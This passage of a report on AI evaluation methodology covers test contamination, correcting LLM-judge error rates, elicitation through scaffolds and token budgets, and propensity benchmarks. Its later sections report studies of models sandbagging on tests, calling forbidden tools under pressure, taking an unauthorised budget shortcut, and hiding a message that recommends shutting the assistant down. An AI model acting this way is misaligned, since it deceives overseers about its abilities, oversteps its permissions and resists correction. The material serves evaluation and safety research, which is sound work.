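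Nobody knows how often this method is wrong. OpenAI doesn't report an error rate, how many problems showed strong contamination, or how many points contamination added. A negative result is especially weak evidence, because a model can benefit from having seen a solution without being able to recite it. A developer could measure the method's reliability by training a model on a randomly chosen half of a new test, then counting how often the questioning correctly identifies whether the model was trained on a problem.

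Keeping test questions out of training data is easier than detecting them there later. Test writers can keep tests private, put them behind a password, or add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can use to find the file and filter it out of their training data. A developer may still have access to a private test. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test, a risk Epoch raised in an analysis covered by The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

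### Programs, people and language models as graders

A program is the best grader when the evaluator can specify every acceptable result in advance. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, so the grader can compare mathematical objects instead of wording. Text is harder to check because a program that searches a reply for the word "Paris" will accept both "it is not Paris" and a list of every capital in Europe.

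To grade work such as a research plan or a legal memo, evaluators often use people with a *rubric*, a list of criteria and the credit each one earns. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, for example, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach is slow and expensive. Graders also disagree, so evaluators should have two of them mark some of the same answers independently and report how often they agree.

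Language-model judges can apply a rubric to thousands of transcripts at low cost, but their accuracy varies widely. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, in about 55,000 comparisons. The model agreed with the human choice 68.34 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in human preferences, but a judge that disagrees with people almost a third of the time is still a poor substitute for them on that task. Research cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that judges' accuracy on other tasks ranges from barely better than chance to about 80 percent.

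### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Evaluators can measure a judge's errors by having people label a sample of the transcripts it graded, ideally without seeing its verdicts. For a judge that looks for deception, *sensitivity* is the share of deceptive transcripts it flags, and *specificity* is the share of honest transcripts it does not flag. The people must also label some transcripts that the judge did not flag, or they won't find the deception it missed.

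The judge's flags consist of real cases that it caught and honest transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges:

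true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 7 percent of 10,000 transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate of deception is (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.85, or about 2.4 percent. About 212 of the 700 flagged transcripts are deceptive, and the other 488, about 70 percent, are false alarms. Even a judge that looks this accurate produces mostly false alarms, because honest transcripts are so common that a 5 percent error rate on them yields more flags than the deceptive transcripts do.

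Lee and colleagues show that raw judge scores overstate low rates and understate high ones. For the judge in this example, the bias switches direction at a true rate of one-third. The bias matters most for rare behaviours, which are often the ones safety evaluators care about.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If an evaluator estimates a specificity of 0.95 from 200 transcripts that people labeled honest, the uncertainty is about 3 percentage points either way. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to almost 6 percent, even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity exactly. With 2,000 honest transcripts, the range narrows to roughly 1.2 to 3.5 percent. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because a random sample of 500 transcripts would contain only about 12 deceptive ones. Evaluators can write or provoke more, but a judge may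 spot staged deception more easily than real deception.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects an LLM judge's bias without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. The evaluator measures the bias on a small set of human labels and subtracts it from the judge's average on a large set. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents this method as an alternative to building better judges.

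In the deception example, the judge flags 7.0 percent of the 10,000 transcripts. The evaluator draws another 500 at random and has people label them. The judge flags 38 of these (7.6 percent), while people find 13 deceptive (2.6 percent), so the judge's rate is 5.0 points too high. Subtracting this from 7.0 percent gives a corrected estimate of 2.0 percent. If the 500 are a random sample from the same population, this method is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate.

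The method is not always worth using, though. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for its variance. With the sensitivity, specificity and true rate assumed above, the formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.0 percentage point, compared with about 0.7 from the 500 human labels alone. The basic method does worse here because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. A refined version called PPI++ corrects this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. In this example, PPI++ would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points, a modest improvement on the human labels alone for 10,000 extra judgements.

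### Checking the judge on each model

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators would like to measure a judge's errors once and apply the correction to every model they test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this, even if a new model's true rate is very different, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't allow it, because it needs labels from the population under test.

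Fiedler tested whether judges meet that condition by having them grade two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. He scored each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar gap. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

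A mismatch can severely distort comparisons between models because the formula divides by the judge's quality, so the error grows as that quality falls. In the more severe of the two subjects, sharing one set of labels between the models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Raw scores were also unreliable. Even in mathematics, where the models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts gave a gap of 4.6 points in the wrong direction.

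These were small models and weak judges. The judges that frontier developers use may be more consistent, but an evaluator can't assume so without checking. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model, then reporting the judge's quality on each model and the difference in quality between models, with uncertainty intervals. If the difference is clearly not zero, each model needs its own correction. If the judge's quality is low on any model, another correction method may not help much, and the evaluator should treat every estimate more cautiously.

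## Drawing out what a model can do

Even with sound tasks and an accurate grader, a model can score badly because the evaluator set it up badly. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 13.3 percent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games played without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn, and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

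OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, replaces old material with a summary. The score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later measured a similar effect on a newer model.

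### The procedure

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends starting elicitation with a baseline and a small pilot study, so that evaluators can tell which changes helped. An evaluator can then work through the setup in roughly this order:

1. Rewrite the prompt until the model understands the task and the required format, and ask it to plan or to split the task into parts.
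2. Supply the tools a capable user would have, such as a command line or web access, and check that they work.
3. Try several scaffolds, for example one that summarises earlier work or one in which copies of the model criticise each other.
4. Raise the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.
5. Raise the token budget until the score stops rising.
6. Decide how many attempts the model gets, and whether it learns that an attempt has failed.
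7. Remove refusals, for instance by testing a version without safeguards, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it.
8. Fine-tune the model on similar tasks, if the evaluator has the access this requires.

How many of the steps an evaluator should take depends on whom they are worried about. A novice with a public chatbot will manage the first step at most. A well-funded group that has stolen the model can do all eight, and a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove the model's refusals.

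Failed runs show what to change next. METR (2024) published guidelines that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- "Spurious" failures have a simple fix that works on nearly any task. The scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, for example. Evaluators should correct these wherever they appear, even in the final test.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to cure them on practice tasks, then count any that remain in the final test as failures.
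- "Tradeoffs" come from habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens. Evaluators may treat these as spurious, or work on them in practice and count the rest.

METR called its advice informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The sorting also requires judgement that can change the score, so METR says evaluators must never use their discretion over excluded or repeated runs to lower the total. This rule guards against a developer who wants its model to look harmless, but it doesn't prevent overestimates.

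### Keeping the final test separate

An evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup to the same tasks will eventually fit it to those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its July 2026 guidance recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

| Set | Size | Use |
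|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading the outputs |
| Tuning | 70 to 80 percent | Choosing prompts, settings and other parts of the setup |
| Evaluation | 20 to 30 percent | The reported result, after tuning has ended |

The percentages are a rule of thumb. With thousands of tasks, a much smaller share is enough for tuning.

To see how the mistake inflates a score, suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts that make no difference to its performance. Luck will typically move each score about 4.6 points away from 30. The best of the 20 scores will average about 39 percent, so an evaluator who reports it will overstate the model's success rate by nearly 9 points on average. On fresh tasks, the winning prompt would average 30 percent again. Real tuning can inflate the score further, because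 a prompt may contain hints that help only on the tasks used to tune it.

Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. If the evaluator keeps 25 of the 100 tasks for the final test and runs each once, the typical chance error is about 9 points, as large as the bias that the split removed. Small benchmarks are therefore poorly suited to elicitation, however the evaluator divides them.

METR allows evaluators to fix spurious failures during the final test, which partly conflicts with the Network's rule that nobody should look at the evaluation set while tuning. Fixing a crash does no harm if the evaluators wrote down beforehand what counts as a crash. But if they rewrite the prompt after seeing which held-out tasks failed, they need new held-out tasks.

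### One attempt or ten

Evaluators often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row, so its pass@10 is about 65 percent.

Suppose an attacker is using the model to find a way into a piece of software and has a private copy to practise on. Failed attempts barely set the attacker back, nobody notices them, and the attacker can see at once when one works. For this attacker, 65 percent is a better estimate of the danger than 10 percent.

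The figure misleads when any of those conditions doesn't hold. If the target is a live network, and each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of success over ten attempts falls from 65 to 18 percent. If the output is a laboratory plan, each attempt may take weeks, and a novice with ten different plans can't tell which one is right. Pass@10 can also make guessing look like skill, since random answers to four-option questions score 94 percent.

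The formula also gives the wrong result when *p* is averaged over different tasks. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others has a 10 percent success rate too, but its pass@10 is still 10 percent. Evaluators should run each task repeatedly instead of applying the formula to a benchmark average.

Ten attempts normally use ten times as many tokens as one, so comparing them directly is unfair. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the success rate rose from 41.7 percent with one long attempt to 60.6 percent with ten short ones. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newer models did worse, presumably because hard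 mathematics needs longer attempts.

Telling a model whether its answer was right and letting it try again also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each was correct and 9.3 when it did not. Even the 9.3-point gain is inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, including ones the model later abandoned. Someone writing an exploit can get this feedback by running it, but someone asking an open-ended biology question usually has no such feedback.

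### One model under two scaffolds

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model, 62.7 percent with a standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with one called the Provider Adapter. Both scores appeared on the same day in September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out the model. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and published the report, has both scaffolds. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapter uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations.

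The two best scores come from different effort settings, so it is fairer to compare along the rows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At every setting the scaffold made a difference of at least 35 points. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal with the standard scaffold and hardly at all with the adapter. Nor is more effort always better: with the standard scaffold, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. An evaluator who tuned the effort first and the scaffold second would have spent a lot of money on a setting that turned out to be nearly irrelevant. (The adapter runs were also cheaper.)

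ARC Prize regards the two scaffolds as measuring different things. The standard one is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The adapter result is the better guide to what Astra makes possible for its users, since they have those features. Even in comparisons, identical conditions can favour one model over another if some developers trained their models to rely on retained reasoning.

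Comparing one model's score on a non-standard harness with another's on the standard scaffold makes progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard scaffold. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain.

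### Token budgets in cyber tests

Evaluators cap the tokens an agent may use because long runs cost money, and until late 2025 a higher cap seldom changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that newer models can use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

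These runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million limit, and none reached $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. That is small compared with the harm a wrong release decision could do, but it adds up over many models and setups.

AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, used the same kind of measure as METR, based on how long humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete. At 80 percent reliability, the best models completed hacking tasks that take humans about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest ones first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network exercise that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

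The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, and over the past year the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. Governments that track progress with a small fixed budget will tend to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

Larger token budgets help more in some fields than in others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five other benchmarks and measured how much scores rose when the models could use more tokens than published evaluations typically allow. The gain was about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, although they used only 12 FrontierMath problems. It was 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where typical budgets already run to 16 million tokens. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an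 agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores are lower bounds.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The obstacles so far are accidental, but a model can also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. This undermines elicitation because everything above assumes that the model is trying. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error. A model might sandbag to get past a safety check, or a dishonest developer might train it to. A failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill can have much the same effect if it hides the skill instead.

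*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice models that underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using *probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers, so it classified only one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

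Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from so few models. Even if the team had caught both sandbaggers, the method's true detection rate could still have been as low as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that a method catches at least 90 percent of sandbaggers, a team would have to catch 29 out of 29, and those 29 would have to be typical of the models evaluators will face.

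Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a problem for someone who wants to accuse a developer or a model of sandbagging, but an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do can train it and report the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training.

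Training on other tests did not work, however, so evaluators who use this remedy need correct answers to the kind of task they are worried about. Experts have to supply these for dangerous tasks, and for tasks beyond human ability there may be no correct answers to use. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models deliberately trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to.

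*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) criticises the usual practice of building one sandbagging model and seeing whether a detector can tell it from an honest one. It proposes repeated rounds in which the opponent adapts to the detector. This seems right, because a detection rate depends on how hard the opponent tries to avoid detection. In a trial game with simpler models, Taylor and colleagues' team had mostly succeeded with the methods that later failed.

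*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, without needing to know a model's true ability. It gives the model harmless data-analysis questions and tells it that a high score will lead to some of its abilities being removed. If the model deliberately does badly, it is willing to sandbag, though this doesn't reveal whether it did so on any other test. A third approach is to find the mechanism inside the model that causes sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers auditors a method for this, and acknowledges that the method could also help someone train a model to resist them.

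### From "we could not elicit it" to "it cannot do it"

Suppose a team has done all this and the model still solves only 5 percent of the dangerous tasks. Concluding that the model can't do them reliably assumes that the elicitation was adequate, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that in 2024 the institute had a long way to go before it could claim that its elicitation came close to the most a motivated attacker might achieve.

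Some evidence strengthens the conclusion that a model lacks an ability. METR suggests having a second team try to beat the first team's score, and testing the whole procedure on a model with a known, deliberately hidden ability. If the procedure misses that ability, its failure to find others is weak evidence that they are absent. Fine-tuning on similar tasks helps rule out sandbagging, and a score that stays flat as the budget grows helps rule out a shortage of tokens. However, a method nobody has thought of might still raise the score. The evidence therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, for example that four people working for three weeks, with fine-tuning and 50 million tokens per attempt, could not raise the score above 5 percent. A reader can then judge whether an attacker would try harder.

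Flat curves deserve particular suspicion. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its end rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. Each of their FrontierMath curves comes from 60 attempts, so "flat" means that no attempt first succeeded in the second half of the budget. Zero new successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a true gain of up to about 5 points from that last doubling. Curves can also flatten because of the scaffold. With the standard scaffold, Astra's gains shrank as its effort rose from medium to max (16, then 4.5, then 3.4 points), and someone extending that curve would probably have predicted a ceiling far below 98 percent.

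One response is to add a *safety margin* to the measured score to cover improvements that others may find later. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient and, ideally, to check this later against what the model turned out to do. METR has also outlined research that could help set the margin. The most useful study would probably take models that were tested before release, retest them every year with the latest scaffolds, and record how far the original scores fell short. Different fields would need separate margins. A few points might be enough for medical questions like those in HealthBench, but on ARC-AGI-3, changing the scaffold alone raised the score by more than 35 points.

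Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop. METR's rule lets them stop after fixing the five main causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing, which is practical but arbitrary. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. It also wants to use runs with small token budgets to forecast results at large ones. Researchers could test such forecasts on data they already have, by fitting a curve to the first 5 million tokens of each run and predicting success at 50 million. They should fit the curve on older models and test it on newer ones, because newer models gain more from large budgets and a formula that works on last year's models may underestimate the next.

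## Measuring what a model tends to do

The setup of a propensity test largely decides its result, so the evaluator has to say which situations count and how much each one counts. A *propensity rate* is the chance of a behaviour in each situation, weighted by how often that situation arises in use:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the model behaves this way in situation i, wᵢ is that situation's share of real use, and the shares add up to 1.

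Suppose an agent does office jobs with an approved tool, and the bad behaviour is bypassing a security rule. The tool fails in 1 percent of jobs. The numbers below are invented.

| | Tool works | Tool fails | Rate in use | Rate in a test where the tool always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 40% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Model B | 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 10% |

In use, Model B breaks the rule about twice as often as Model A, even though it looks four times safer in the stress test. The stress test is still useful because it identifies the 1 percent of jobs that cause 80 percent of Model A's violations. The ranking also depends on how common each kind of job is. If the tool failed in more than about 3 percent of jobs, perhaps because somebody was sabotaging it, Model B would be the better choice.

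Companies can estimate the weights from their usage logs, but outsiders usually can't, and a new product has no logs. The benchmarks below don't weight their situations by real use, so their overall scores are rates for the mix of situations their designers chose.

### Scenarios that apply pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the server, not its request, is at fault. The agent then receives twelve messages, one at a time, each more urgent than the last. Depending on the version of the test, they stress a deadline, money, scarce resources, a threat to the agent, an offer of more power, or a lack of oversight. The agent gets up to 12 turns before each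 new message, and the run counts against the model if it calls the forbidden tool even once.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (such as a model copying itself or acquiring resources). Each is run under six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The researchers tested 12 models, then repeated the test after giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name. For example, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, while the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

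| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than o3-mini without pressure and far worse under pressure, so the ranking depends on the situation. The effect of the tool's name is probably the most useful result for developers, because it suggests that some models respond more to an alarming word than to the described harm.

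The effect of pressure is harder to interpret. A run can last 156 turns at full pressure but only 12 without it, so the model has many more chances to call the forbidden tool. A control with twelve neutral reminders would show how much of the rise comes from the pressure itself. The forbidden tool is also the only one that works, which is rare in ordinary use. Another weakness is that four of the tested models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped write and check the scenarios, although 54 human reviewers then screened the results.

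### Ordinary tasks with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid dramatic scenarios by building seven tasks of the kind a company might give an agent working at a command line. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team has run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt doesn't mention this shortcut, so the agent has to find it in the files and tools. A program then checks whether the agent used it.

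Every task comes in eight versions that change one condition at a time. Ten models attempted each version three times, for 1,680 runs in total, and took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1 percent). The published figures imply these rates for six of the versions, with 210 runs each:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open (baseline) | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
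| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Approved route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

Blocking the approved route had by far the largest effect, and raising the stakes had none. This agrees with part of the PropensityBench result, because the safe tool there never works either, but it gives less support to the idea that urgent language drives the behaviour.

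The 5.1 percent figure includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, and it gives the blocked route an eighth of the weight. If approved routes were blocked in 1 percent of real jobs, the baseline and blocked rates would combine to about 2.1 percent. That figure would still apply only to these seven tasks. Three of the tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and two Gemini models produced 57. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, which puts an upper limit on their rates in these tasks but doesn't show that the rates are zero.

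Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of risk in deployment. The tasks are short, with no live users or irreversible consequences. The blocked version also changes two things at once, closing the approved route and leaving the agent able to get around the block.

### Finding out what changes the rate

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measures how a model's rate of bad behaviour changes with the situation, rather than the absolute rate. The team built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant picks out messages for a chief executive, and the bad action is to leave out a message that recommends shutting the assistant down.

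They then varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal of its own. These included a conflict between its goal and its users' wishes, a threat to replace it, and whether the bad action would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

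P(bad action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current setting. The effects add up on the *log-odds* scale. A factor that contributes 0.69 doubles the odds, which takes a rate from about 1 to 2 percent, or from 33 to 50 percent. The analysis is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each effect and narrows the range as data come in, so every estimate has an uncertainty interval.

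The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. Where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they raised the rate in 92 percent of cases. That consistency across models and environments is better evidence of a general tendency than a high rate in one scenario.

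To compare the two groups of factors, the team averaged how much behaviour the strategic factors explained alone and how much more they explained when added to the others. By this measure, strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the explained behaviour overall, and for 30 to 70 percent in most individual models. Järviniemi and colleagues say it's unclear whether half is a lot. They found no clear trend in this share as models became more capable. More capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflicts, but the team suspects that part of this has a harmless cause. In one environment, recent Claude models facing a conflict didn't send an urgent email as instructed, often because they first asked the user for clarification.

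In the first versions of the study's environments, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the team had to adjust the environments until the models misbehaved. Such adjustments can bias the results, a problem that affects most research on rare behaviour. Suppose an evaluator rewrites a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the rate of misbehaviour fall. Almost any change would have lowered the rate somewhat, because the evaluator selected wording that happened to work with the threat in place. The team calls this *circular analysis*. To limit it, they tested each adjustment on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

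This makes the comparisons between factors fairer, but the team still adjusted the environments to produce bad behaviour. The effects may differ in ordinary use, and some of the models generated statements that they were being tested. An effect on the odds also can't replace a rate, because doubling a rate of one in a million matters much less than doubling a rate of one in ten.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether models act for the sake of results. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the bad action would work. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, models nearly stopped taking a permitted shortcut when it was made useless. This may be because the shortcut served the assigned task, so its usefulness was easy to see, while the signs that an action would fail in Järviniemi and colleagues' study were often subtle. Models may be much more inclined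 to finish the job they were given than to protect themselves, but neither study tested this directly.

### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

More capability rarely hurts, but a tendency can be harmful when it is too strong or too weak. An agent that never asks permission may exceed its authority, and one that asks about everything is useless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* therefore describes each test item by an *ideal band*, the range of a tendency within which a model is likely to succeed.

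Suppose a model that prefers red objects has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The second item therefore has a wider band of preference strengths that lead to the right choice. On either item, a model inside the band should succeed almost every time.

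The formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for each limit of the band, which is why the paper calls it *bilogistic*:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and l and u are the item's lower and upper limits. The first curve falls towards zero when the tendency is too weak, and the second when it is too strong. Two adjustments make the results comparable between narrow and wide bands, where r = (u − l)/2 is half the band's width:

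a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The first makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, starting from a basic steepness a. The second sets the probability of success to 1 at the middle of the band. For a band from −2 to 4 with a = 1, a model at θ = 1 always succeeds, a model at −2 succeeds about 52 percent of the time, and one at −3.5 about 11 percent. If there is no upper limit, the curve for that limit drops out and leaves a standard formula from item response theory.

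To estimate θ, the evaluator finds the value that makes the model's observed successes and failures most likely. A language model, GPT-4.1, sets the limits of each band by reading the item and applying a written rubric. This partly answers Voudouris and colleagues' complaint about item response theory, because an item's limits no longer depend on which other systems took the test. However, the limits do depend on GPT-4.1 reading the rubric correctly.

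The researchers tried this on 12 models and four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, avoiding company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They instructed each model to show a tendency at levels from −3 to +3 and checked whether the estimates tracked those levels. In most cases the correlation was at least 0.9. This shows that the method can detect a tendency set by the prompt, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model's own tendencies are stable.

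Predicting which questions a model will get right is a harder test. The researchers tried this on six existing benchmarks, first using only the abilities each question demands and then adding tendencies. They scored the predictions by the chance of ranking a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding tendencies raised the score by a small but real 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 on benchmarks it had. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they haven't tested this.

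*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness, need for power and Machiavellianism. The October 2026 release contains 8,376 multiple-choice items, which GPT-4o wrote using rubrics from human experts. GPT-5.1 then judged each item's band without being given the intended band. It matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5 percent of the items and came within one level on both for 83.2 percent. Exact agreement ranged from 6.2 percent for psychopathy to 62.1 percent for cooperativeness.

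These figures show that two language models read the rubrics in roughly the same way. Romero and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for the bands, and they haven't yet measured any model with the battery. Every intended band also extends to one end of the scale, so no single item penalises both too much and too little of a tendency. Researchers could still combine items to locate a model between the extremes, but someone first needs to show that the scores predict what agents do.

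### Automated auditing

Writing realistic scenarios by hand is slow. In *automated auditing*, one language model creates the situation, plays the user, and often invents the results of tool calls, while the model under test responds. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has released two tools of this kind.

Petri starts from short instructions in plain English, such as "see whether the model hides a mistake from its manager". An auditor model turns them into a scenario, talks to the model being tested over many turns, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript on qualities such as deception, and people can read the worst-scoring ones. This method suits a broad search for problems nobody has defined precisely.

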